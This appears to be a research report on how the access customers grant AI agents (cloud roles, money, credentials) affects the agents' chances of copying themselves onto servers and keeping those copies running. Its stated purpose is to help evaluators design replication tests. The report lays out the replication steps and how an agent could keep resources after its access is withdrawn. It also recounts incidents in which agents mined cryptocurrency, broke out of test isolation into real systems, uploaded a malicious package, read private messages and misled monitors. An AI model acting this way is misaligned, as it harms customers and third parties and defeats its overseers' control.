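The table separates what an agent of each type usually holds from the largest grants the sources describe. The entries for office agents and personal assistants are based on less evidence than the others.

| Type of agent | Usual credentials and scope | Spending limit | Approval | Record of actions | Largest grant described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The developer's user account, with permission checks | That of any paid account within reach | An automated check on most Claude Code plans; otherwise often the user | Commands appear in the session | Any shell command, with checks switched off |
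| Agent with a cloud role | A person's cloud login or an identity of its own | The cloud account's own limits | Depends on the program that runs the agent | Clearer when the agent has its own identity | An AI company employee's tools, including cloud jobs |
| Office agent | Connectors to company records, email or documents | Little documented | Often optional once an event starts the agent | Often unclear for single runs | Automatic work with no person involved |
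| Browser agent | Websites where the user is logged in | That of the saved payment method | Often only for logins and payments | Some let the user watch live | A whole task after one instruction |
| Personal assistant | Whatever accounts the owner connects | That of the connected accounts | Chosen by the owner | Little documented | A card number or an open payment service |
| Shopping agent | A card or token that works once | The amount approved | The customer, for each purchase | A list of spending in the wallet | A company card or standing account |
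| Agent opening hosting accounts | The customer's Stripe login and the new accounts' credentials | $100 a month per provider by default | Sign-in and terms of service | Spending by provider | The customer's chosen limit at over 60 providers |

### Do customers routinely grant broad access?

The claim has good support for coding agents. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the checks switched off, and a large minority of users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell. These figures measure real use, but they come from one company and cover one product. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise them, because it was arguing that its new default was safer than manual approval.

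The host of the 80,000 Hours episode says that most people who use agents at technology companies skip the permission checks. Anthropic's figures fit this if it means that most users have done so at some point, since 62% had switched the checks off or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. The figures don't show that most users skip the checks every day. They also cover all kinds of Claude Code users, and employees of technology companies may well be less cautious than average.

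Customers who build their own agents appear more careful. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

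These percentages are also uncertain. An agent with one weak restriction counts as having a safeguard, while Anthropic may not be able to see a strong safeguard in the customer's own software. The sample counts actions rather than agents, so it gives extra weight to long programming jobs. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones, so an average over all agents probably overstates how well supervised the agents most relevant to replication are.

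Customers do not always grant an agent all its access at the start. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request a missing credential, token or other access. Developers in the middle of a job will often supply what the agent requests, so its initial permissions may understate the access it has later in the session.

For organisations as a whole, the evidence is mostly about adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues caution that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether those agents could read one mailbox or administer the company's whole cloud account.

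The idea that customers routinely give agents large sums to spend freely has the least support. Link's customers approve each purchase, and Stripe Projects starts with a monthly cap for each provider. Businesses can choose looser controls, and Mercury's cards and Ant International's accounts may encourage this, but both products are only a few months old. An agent with a cloud login can also run up a bill by starting servers, even if it has no payment card.

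## How would the results change if agents began with customer-granted access?

Access to a customer's cloud account would help a weak agent much more than a strong one. The account comes with an identity that the provider has already checked and a way to pay. Early agents had great trouble getting either, but an agent that could get both on its own would gain little from being given them. Either way, the agent still has to set up a server, install a working copy and keep it running.

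The size of the difference is uncertain because none of RepliBench, the Fudan and Palisade replication tests, or the trials with real businesses compared the same model on the same task with and without a customer's access. One can still work out which steps that access removes, and several cases from 2025 and 2026 show what agents have done with access they already had.

### Six steps from three starting points

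The table compares three hypothetical agents, each trying to put a copy of itself on a rented server and keep it there. The first has only a machine to work on and a connection to a model, the second also has a few hundred dollars on a payment card, and the third has a role in a customer's cloud account that lets it start servers.

| Step | Machine and model only | A few hundred dollars | A customer's cloud role |
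|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The agent must pass it | The agent must pass it | The customer has passed it |
| Payment | The agent must find money and a way to pay | Done, if the provider accepts the card | The provider bills the customer |
| Processor quota | That of a new account | That of a new account | Whatever the customer has and isn't using |
| Server set-up | The agent must do it | The agent must do it | The agent must do it, within the role's scope |
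| Installing a copy | The agent must do it | The agent must do it | Usually the agent must do it |
| Staying running | The agent must earn the running cost | Paid for days or weeks | The customer pays until somebody stops it |

Money by itself removes only one of these steps completely. At the GPU prices that Air and colleagues give, $300 also pays to keep a copy online for 6 to 12 days. But a large cloud provider will still want to know who the customer is. Money is much more useful with a hosting company that asks for no documents.

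The cloud role removes the identity check and the payment step if it can start servers, but not if it can only read bills. Some roles supply more than the table shows. In the Shanghai cluster test, for example, the agent issued one command and the cluster made the copy, so the agent had almost nothing to install.

None of the three agents receives the weights of a commercial model, so an agent that runs on one can copy only its scaffold.

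### How much computing power can a new account rent?

Cloud providers set quotas that cap how much a customer can run at once, so an agent that opens an account and adds a card still can't get unlimited servers. According to Google Cloud's documentation, quotas protect other users from sudden spikes in demand, differ between projects, and may grow as a customer uses the service more.

AWS counts its quotas in virtual processors, the units of processing power in a rented machine. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas of five virtual processors per region for standard machines and zero for every family of machines with GPUs or other AI chips. Customers can ask for more, and AWS also raises quotas automatically with use.

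Some accounts start with even less. In the forum thread *New AWS India account*, a customer with a quota of one virtual processor could not start a t3.micro, a very small server that needs two. According to the reply, new accounts may get less than the standard defaults. AWS often approves small increases automatically but sends larger requests to its support staff, who consider the potential for abuse among other things. An increase typically takes a couple of days.

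Having money doesn't guarantee access to GPUs. Google gives new customers $300 of credit, but the trial terms quoted in *Can't create instances with GPUs* prohibit them from adding GPUs to their virtual machines or requesting a higher quota. In *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a user with the credit and a verified billing account complains that the quota for the GPU they wanted was zero. Switching to a paid account may not be enough either. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a paying customer could request only a value "between 0 and 0" because of the account's usage history.

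Microsoft's Azure has similar limits. When Kale (2026) could not put a basic web application online, a Microsoft moderator explained that the new subscription had a quota of zero virtual processors in that region. A volunteer moderator told JR JR (2025), in *Upgraded my Azure subscription from trial to pay-as-you-go*, that moving to a paid plan does not by itself raise the quotas.

Most of this evidence comes from support forums, where customers have no reason to post if their quota rose without trouble. The posts show that new accounts sometimes get no GPUs, even when the customer is willing to pay, but they don't show how often this happens.

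An established account can have a far higher quota. The older forum thread *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances* quotes an AWS answer that gives a default of 1,152 virtual processors for standard machines and warns that new accounts may start lower. That would be enough for 576 servers with two virtual processors each, while a quota of five is enough for two. The two defaults come from different years and possibly different regions, so they are not a clean comparison of old and new accounts.

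An account's age alone doesn't guarantee a GPU quota. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, Google automatically refused miend's request despite the account's long billing history, and Google's sales team wouldn't help because the project was personal and not part of an organisation. A company that has only run a website may also have no GPU quota for its agent to use, while one that trains models may have plenty, though its own machines could be using all of it.

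Quotas therefore matter most for weight-based replication, which usually needs a GPU. An agent with $500 and a new account might be unable to get one even after passing the identity check. An agent with a role in an AI company's cloud account could start a GPU server within minutes. A new account with five virtual processors is probably enough to start scaffold-only replication.

### A worked example

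The following numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Each is the chance that the agent completes a step once it has completed the earlier ones. The third row combines the quota with the server set-up and assumes a small server is enough.

| Step | Invented chance of success |
|---|---|
| Pass the identity check | 0.05 |
| Arrange payment | 0.5 |
| Set up a server within the quota | 0.9 |
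| Install a working copy | 0.6 |
| Keep it running for a month | 0.3 |

An agent that starts with nothing must complete all five steps:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00405

This is about 0.4%, or one success in 247 attempts. If a customer's cloud role supplies the first two steps, only the other three remain:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162

The chance is now 16.2%, 40 times as high. The multiple depends only on the steps the grant supplies (1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40), so changing the chance of installing a copy would change both percentages but not their ratio.

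| Starting point | Overall chance | Compared with starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | |
| Money, with an identity check | 0.8% | 2 times |
| Money, with no identity check | 16.2% | 40 times |
| Customer's cloud role | 16.2% | 40 times |
| Customer's cloud role, with close monitoring | 5.4% | 13 times |
| Role on a cluster that makes the copies | 30% | 74 times |

In this example, where there is an identity check, money only doubles the chance of success, because the check is by far the hardest step. A test that gave an agent a larger budget would therefore miss most of the effect of a customer's account.

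The row with monitoring assumes that the owner watches the account closely enough to cut a copy's chance of staying online for a month from 0.3 to 0.1. That removes two thirds of the successes, but the agent is still 13 times as likely to succeed as one that starts with nothing. To cancel the advantage, monitoring would have to cut the chance of staying online to 0.0075.

Now suppose a much stronger model has a 95% chance of passing the identity check and the same chance of arranging payment. With the other numbers unchanged, it succeeds 14.6% of the time when it starts from nothing and 16.2% of the time with the grant, a relative increase of only about 11%. A model this good would probably be better at the later steps too. If all five chances were 0.95, the grant would raise the success rate from 77% to 86%, again a relative increase of about 11%.

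It is unclear which of these cases is closer to the models of late 2026, because the failed identity checks in RepliBench date from early 2025. If current models can pass such checks reliably, a test that gives agents nothing at the start will produce nearly the same result as one that gives them a customer's account. If they still fail nearly every time, the test that gives them nothing could understate the risk by a large factor.

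The gap can be much wider if the agent needs a GPU quota. Suppose a new account has a 20% chance of getting one in time, which is again an invented number. An agent that needs a GPU and starts from nothing then succeeds 0.08% of the time. With a role in an account that already has the quota, it succeeds 16.2% of the time, or 200 times as often. If the account has no quota but the same 20% chance of getting one, the agent succeeds 3.2% of the time.

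Grants also differ between customers. If one agent in ten has a suitable cloud role and the other nine have nothing useful, the average success rate is about 2%, and the agents with the role account for roughly four fifths of the successes. A test that reproduced only the typical customer's grant would miss most of those successes. Anthropic's data on skipped permission checks don't show how many agents can start servers, so they can't be used to estimate the real proportion.

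All these percentages apply only to agents that try to copy themselves. If one in 10,000 agents ever tried, a million agents would make 100 attempts. The expected number of successes would be 0.4 if they all started from nothing and 16 if they all had the cloud role.

### Why multiplication could overstate the effect

The calculation assumes that agents given an account do as well at the later steps as agents that obtained one themselves. Agents given an account may do worse, because a difficult first step filters out weaker attempts.

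Suppose that one attempt in ten follows a good plan. Those attempts pass the identity check half the time and, once past it, complete the remaining steps 80% of the time. The other nine attempts never pass the check, but would complete the remaining steps 20% of the time if somebody gave them an account. Evaluators who looked only at the agents that got through would see an 80% success rate for the later steps. If they gave every agent an account, the rate would be:

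0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Multiplying would have predicted 80%, about three times too much.

The opposite error is also plausible, because a customer's account may already contain working servers, a private network and scripts for installing software, all of which make the later steps easier than in an empty account. The customer's documentation could help too. Evaluators can find out which effect is larger only by giving the same agent the same task with and without customer-granted access.

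### What can the customer still do?

A customer who lends an agent her account keeps control of it. She can revoke the agent's access, read the record of what it did, limit its spending, and expect a call from the provider if something looks wrong. An agent that opened an account with a forged identity card would have no customer overseeing it. The provider could still close the account, but it would first have to notice the fraud.

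These protections depend on how carefully the customer uses them. A record of the agent's actions helps only if somebody reads it. Withdrawing a login stops new commands, but a server the agent has already started will usually keep running until somebody shuts it down.

Lower spending limits work better. The quota also acts as a limit, and AWS lets customers set an alarm that warns them when they approach it. An agent that started several GPU servers in a small company's account would probably trigger the alarm or hit the quota, but one more GPU in a large company's account could go unnoticed for much longer.

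In one real case, an agent misused resources that its owner had provided. ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, could run programs on cloud servers with GPUs during its training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME began using some of those GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody bypass the firewall. Its tasks didn't call for either action.

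ROME did not need to open an account or pay for computing power, because the team had already supplied it. Mining can also turn computing power directly into money, whereas most acquisition tests check whether an agent can turn money into computing power.

The owner's monitoring eventually exposed the mining. When Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic, the team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. The violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs. The team found the cause by comparing the times of the firewall's alerts with its records of the agent's commands. A customer without firewall alerts or a record of the agent's commands might have discovered the mining only from the bill.

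ROME completed only about 25% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so this kind of misuse evidently doesn't require the best models of 2026. Its owner had given it far more processing power than most customers give their agents.

The case is weak evidence about replication. In its account of the incident, the team does not mention ROME copying itself or report how much ROME mined or in what share of runs, so we can't tell whether the mining would have paid for even one server. The team believes the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an agent for completing tasks. This is plausible, but the team does not describe an experiment that tested it. Neither Alibaba nor the researchers immediately answered questions from Axios, which covered the case in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

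### What remains after the grant ends

An agent that runs a copy in a customer's account is using the customer's resources. It has its own resources only if something remains after the customer finds out and withdraws everything she can.

| What the agent has obtained | What happens when the customer withdraws its login |
|---|---|
| A server in the customer's account | It usually keeps running until somebody shuts it down |
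| Another credential for the same account | It may keep working until somebody cancels it |
| A hosting account in the customer's name | It stays open until the customer or the provider closes it |
| Money in a wallet that only the agent controls | The customer cannot take it back |
| A copy on a computer that the customer does not control | It continues while it has power, a connection and a model to call |

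The customer can recover the server, the credential and the hosting account once she knows about them, but she has no direct way to recover the money or stop the outside copy.

This changes how to read the worked example. The 16.2% is the chance that a copy runs for a month in the customer's account, where she could end it at any time. To become independent, the copy would need an account or a machine of its own. If it had to open an account, it would face the identity check and the payment step after all. With the same invented chances of 0.05 and 0.5, at most 0.4% of attempts would get that far:

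0.162 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00405

Customer-granted access therefore postpones the hard steps for an agent that needs an independent account, but doesn't remove them. It does give the agent more time to work on them, and possibly money from the customer's resources. A month of attempts could considerably raise its chance of getting an account if providers treated each application separately. The agent could also avoid the identity check by taking over a poorly protected computer, as in the Palisade test.

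A purchase that the customer approved can also give the agent more access than the customer intended. The main example in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is an agent with permission to spend $20 on an isolated server that can only read data. The price, the seller and the receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's login. A system that checks only the payment would find nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang also point out that a refund may return the money without cancelling the credential it bought.

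A spending limit does not stop an agent from acquiring free resources. In another of their examples, the agent signs up under four names and gets four free workers, although the customer meant to allow only one.

Cloud providers already prevent part of this problem. In AWS, for example, permission to start a server is separate from permission to give that server a particular role, so an agent with only the first permission can start a server but can't give it an administrator's role.

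Zhu and Wang propose a more general check. A separate program would receive each new resource before the agent could use it, query the provider about what the resource can do, and release it only if it fitted the customer's limits. They tested their rules on sequences of events that they wrote, and the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

The results show that the rules can work as designed, but only if every new resource passes through the checking program. A coding agent that can read its user's cloud password could contact the provider directly. The system would therefore be better suited to a company that builds its agents around it than to a developer who runs an agent under her own account.

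### What tests with more access can show

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a test where the agents accidentally began with more access than planned. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that an agent must break into by itself. According to the paper, it has stronger protection than an earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. The agents ran with their cyber safeguards switched off.

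*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The agents were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network, with no logins for it. A mistake in the network's settings let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They still had no logins. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside.

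Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are strong evidence about the later part of the attack, because they make a true success rate much below about 78% unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about an attack from outside. If the agent had got past the outer machines only half the time, its overall success rate would have been about 50%. AISI had no runs without the mistake, so nobody can say how much the mistake helped.

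GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that extra access isn't enough. AISI reports the mistake for the test as a whole, so Sol presumably had the same advantage and still never succeeded. It failed at the steps that came after access, like the GPT-4o agent that had an Azure account but couldn't complete the engineering. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

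The test provides little evidence about acquiring resources. The agents did not have to open an account, pay for a server or install a copy, and they had no internet connection. No security staff were watching the network, so the result can't show how long an agent would have lasted against an attentive owner.

According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. If AISI runs the same models on the same task from both, the difference in success rates will measure how much the initial access helps. The same design would work for replication, with a cloud role in place of the foothold.

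AISI has tested agents that begin with an ordinary worker's access, though from only one starting point. In a study of its own cloud platform, AISI gave an agent the same access as a normal researcher in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. The agent's goals were to get past the limits on its permissions, reach other researchers' data or copy credentials. AISI found that the results applied equally to its live platform. This setup resembles an employee's agent much more closely than a test that begins at a sign-up page does, but it tests one organisation's security, not replication.

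Agents that start with restricted access may also get past those restrictions during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Harm without acquiring anything

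An agent with a customer's access can do serious damage without acquiring money or servers. It could delete a company's records, send private messages to the wrong people or stop important programs. In Anthropic's case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods using only the permissions it already had.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 workplace tasks, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. One of the flags was for using a service's credential to read private messages.

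An agent that did any of this would fail a replication test, even if it started with a customer's account, because it would have obtained no money and made no copy of itself. To capture these actions, evaluators would have to record what the agent did to the customer's data and systems as well as what it acquired.

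## Why do evaluators start agents with little, and how could they choose better?

Every published test gives the agent something to start with, but few give it anything like a customer's cloud account. Evaluators have several reasons for this, but only some of them support giving agents little. The others support only giving every model the same start or testing in a well-sealed environment.

### A stolen model has no customer

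If someone steals a model's weights or an employee leaks them, the model may run on a machine where no customer can withdraw its access and its developer can't switch it off. Kinniment and colleagues had this case in mind when they left escape out of their definition of ARA. They argued that if a system could make large numbers of copies of itself outside human control, one would have to consider what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

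It makes sense to leave a customer's account out of a test of this scenario, but the scenario does include a thief who could help the model. Anyone who runs stolen weights already has suitable hardware and could easily add a payment card or a verified account. Kinniment and colleagues also expected malicious actors to fine-tune a stolen model to bring out more of its ability. A test of an unmodified model with no money therefore covers only the mildest kind of theft, in which the thief starts the model and gives it no further help.

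Evaluators who start an agent with little learn whether an abandoned model could establish itself. They learn much less about an agent that already works inside a company's systems, which is the more common situation for a commercial model.

### Skill, comparison and cost

Starting an agent with little also makes the result depend more on the agent's ability and less on what the evaluator provided. If an agent is given $100,000 and opens a shop, much of that success is due to the money.

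When an agent starts with little, the first hard obstacle can determine the whole result. If Kinniment and colleagues had started all twelve of their tasks at an email provider's sign-up page, they would in effect have measured the same skill twelve times.

Evaluators also need to compare models, for instance to see whether a new one is more dangerous than its predecessor. They can do this with any fixed start, low or high. Every model in Vending-Bench 2 begins with $500, and a replication test could give every model the same cloud role. But a very low start can spoil the comparison, because models that all score zero can't be ranked. This happened with the identity check in RepliBench, which all seven models failed.

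Starting an agent with little is usually cheaper and raises fewer legal problems. An evaluator who copies a real customer's access needs that customer's consent and has to protect their data. An evaluator who gives an agent a real bank account is responsible for what the agent does with the money.

The safety argument is stronger, and events in 2026 support it. AISI tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

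In those runs, the open connection let the agent reach outsiders. If evaluators give an agent a simulated cloud account with full administrator rights in a sealed environment, it will harm nobody unless it gets out. An agent with no money or accounts but a working internet connection can do much more damage. Withholding accounts is therefore a poor substitute for isolation, and giving the agent more at the start need not make a test more dangerous. However, the extra resources take more work to simulate, and the agent may notice the simulation.

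### What a pass or a failure implies

Let p(G) be the highest success rate that an agent can reach with starting resources G. Suppose that H contains everything in G and something more. The agent can ignore the extra resources, so:

p(G) ≤ p(H)

If an agent passes a test when it starts with few resources, that is strong evidence that it would pass with more, but a failure is only weak evidence that it would fail with more. For example, an agent that copies itself in 30% of attempts with only a machine and a model should be able to do at least as well with a customer's account added. If it fails with only the machine and model, it might still succeed with the account. If it can't copy itself even with the account, it can't do so without one.

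The inequality has two weaknesses. First, it concerns the best an agent could do, while a test measures what the agent did. In 2023, the agent built on Claude often objected to using the credentials it had, so extra resources do not always raise a measured score. Second, if an agent starts with a customer's account, the customer may be watching, so the agent could fail even if it would succeed with fewer resources and no one watching.

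A failed test result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that their results did not put an upper limit on the risk from a model, partly because people might build tools that make online services easier for agents to use. One such tool, Stripe Projects, lets an agent open hosting accounts for a signed-in customer. An earlier failure at a sign-up page doesn't show what the same model could do with Stripe Projects.

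### What Anthropic and OpenAI put in their frameworks

*Responsible Scaling*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes a numerical threshold that Anthropic once had for autonomous replication. A model met the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and passing a task meant succeeding in at least one attempt out of ten. IAPS considered the threshold hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

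The starting point could decide whether a model crossed such a line. Suppose an agent must open a verified account and then install a copy of itself, and its chances are the invented ones from the earlier worked example, 5% for the first step and 60% for the second. It completes the task 3% of the time, which is below the line. If the evaluators supply the account, it succeeds 60% of the time, which is well above the line.

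Anthropic dropped replication as a threshold before its 2026 policy, though the change is sometimes dated to that policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, found only a parenthetical note that autonomous replication may warrant attention. The commentary also observed that the older policy had covered theft of a model's weights by the model itself as well as by people, while the new one dealt only with security.

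Version 3.0, a full rewrite of the policy, came 16 months later, in February 2026, and could only have removed what was left. Anthropic's public log of changes up to version 3.3, from May 2026, includes revised thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for replication (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's newer risk assessments instead start with an agent that an organisation has already let in. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" that might use them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. This comes close to specifying a starting point, but to run a test, an evaluator would still have to choose the agent's accounts, permissions and spending limit.

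OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still lists autonomous replication as a research category and has no finished threat model for it. A threat model includes a starting point, so finishing that work would probably produce one. In May 2026, when it published a second document for legal purposes, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines loss of control as risk from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Because it mentions users, it applies to agents that customers run, but it doesn't name accounts, money or permissions. If an agent used a customer's cloud role to start an unwanted copy, the customer's ability to shut the copy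 down would probably determine whether this counted as loss of control.

### How much rests on limited capability

Developers may no longer use replication as a formal threshold, but they still base arguments on what their models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims about the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

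METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

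The review checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not include a new test. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

A low-risk judgement that depends on limited capability holds only for the conditions in which evaluators measured that capability. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company, so the access its employees have is a more relevant starting point for testing the low-risk judgement than a sign-up page. Evaluators will also need to revisit the judgement as models improve, whereas one based mainly on good safeguards might still hold for a more capable model.

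### Better ways to choose

Apollo Research's work on affordances implies that a test result applies to a model together with the resources it was given. An evaluator can also vary an agent's permissions without changing which systems it can reach, for example by giving it the same cloud account once with permission to read bills and once with permission to start servers.

Testing at several levels of access is the most direct way to apply this. AISI already plans two starting points for the next version of its Zero Energy network. The main cost is the number of runs. For a conventional statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed at each level is roughly:

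n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Evaluators need about 73 runs at each level to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 20%, or 292 runs for four levels. Larger differences need far fewer runs. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 292 runs would cost about $49,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a university group might not.

Testing every combination of starting resources can also require too many set-ups. Seven kinds of resource, each either present or absent, make 128 combinations. Starting with everything and removing one kind at a time takes only eight set-ups, but this can miss the effect of resources that can replace each other. If an agent can pay for a server with either a card or a customer's cloud account, removing just one of them changes nothing, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

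Evaluators can also copy the permissions of real agents. AISI did this when it gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of its own cloud platform, and METR went further when it assessed the agents that four AI companies use internally. This is the best way to make a test resemble deployment, but it requires an organisation to reveal who can do what on its systems, which would also be useful to an attacker. The copy also goes out of date as permissions change. Evaluators must choose whose permissions to copy, too, and copying a typical customer's could miss the danger if it comes from the few customers who grant their agents a great deal of access.

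Evaluators can also test each step separately, supplying whatever the earlier steps would have produced. An agent that fails to pay for a server can still attempt the installation on one that the evaluators provide. AISI built RepliBench this way, using a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with an unwanted event and works back to everything necessary for it. Such component tests can mislead because the analysis may miss a route to the event. For example, an agent that can break into a server does not need to pay for one, so its failure to pay would be falsely reassuring. AISI has named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for further work, but considers them a significant challenge because real systems are so complex.

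However they design the test, evaluators who conclude that a model is safe could state the largest grant for which the conclusion holds. They might report, for example, that an agent given $200 a month and a cloud role limited to two small servers could not keep a copy of itself running for a week. A customer could compare this grant with what she plans to give the agent, and a developer could make staying within it a condition of use.

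Such a statement takes more work than it seems to, because somebody has to test the model at the stated limit. Grants also cannot always be ranked by size. An agent with $500 and no identity does not clearly have more or less than an agent with a verified identity and no money, so failure from one start does not show whether an agent would fail from the other. Evaluators may therefore need to state several limits instead of one.

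Evaluators who can test only two starting points could use the inequality above to choose them. One would give the agent only a machine and a model, and the other would add the largest grant that customers are known to make. The best success rate for any start between them must lie between the best rates for these two. If the measured rates are close, the choice of starting point probably matters little for that model. If they are far apart, evaluators need to test the levels in between.

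### Tests that were not offline

Evaluators also have to check that an agent starts with what they think it has. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

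Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 test runs. In a fuller assessment in September, it reported that this search had missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access, and so had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would have been much simpler and would probably have revealed the open connection.

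One of the incidents was also an accidental test of resource acquisition. Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and needed an email address to register. Opening an email account required a phone number, so the model tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy one. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and used it to register. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

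Agents in 2023 often failed to open an email account. Mythos 5 obtained one during a test of something else, apparently without having any account at the start. This shows that an agent may find a way around a sign-up requirement instead of meeting it. But it was a single run, and the model's attempts to pay for something failed, so it is not evidence that the model could pass a bank's identity check.

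Evaluators can't rely on the agent to tell them about its surroundings either. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the models had believed this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that answer despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the case, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning and would have missed the incident. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to these flaws in the models and partly to a failure of operational security.

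A check at the start is not enough if the agent can change its situation later. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that they were trying to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Those agents began in isolation, so evaluators also have to monitor the connection during the run.

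### A reporting template

The template below covers the seven kinds of starting resource and then the conditions that affect how to interpret a result. Its examples describe an imaginary test.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The real case that the start represents | A coding agent in a small company's cloud account |
| Money | Amount, whether real or simulated, and who pays for the model | $200, simulated; the evaluators pay for the model |
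| Identity | Which checks somebody has already passed, and in whose name | The company has passed the cloud provider's check |
| Credentials | Every login within reach and its scope | One role that can start servers but not create logins |
| Computing power | Machines and unused quota | One server, quota for eight more virtual processors, no GPUs |
| Network | Everything the agent can connect to | A simulated cloud provider only |
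| Model | Weights or an interface key, and where the key works | A key that works from any machine |
| Human help | Hints, edited replies and actions by people | None |
| Oversight | Who watches the agent and what they can withdraw | A simulated owner who reads the bill once a week |
| Checks | How and when evaluators confirmed these entries | Connection and login tests before, during and after each run |
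| Limit of the conclusion | The largest grant for which it holds | The resources listed above |

The entry for credentials needs the most care, because an agent can often reach more logins than evaluators meant to give it. Evaluators should search the agent's machine for passwords and keys and try each one, instead of listing only those mentioned in the prompt. They can publish what a login gives access to without publishing the login itself, so a complete template need not help an attacker. If the permissions come from a real organisation, evaluators may have to describe them only in general terms.
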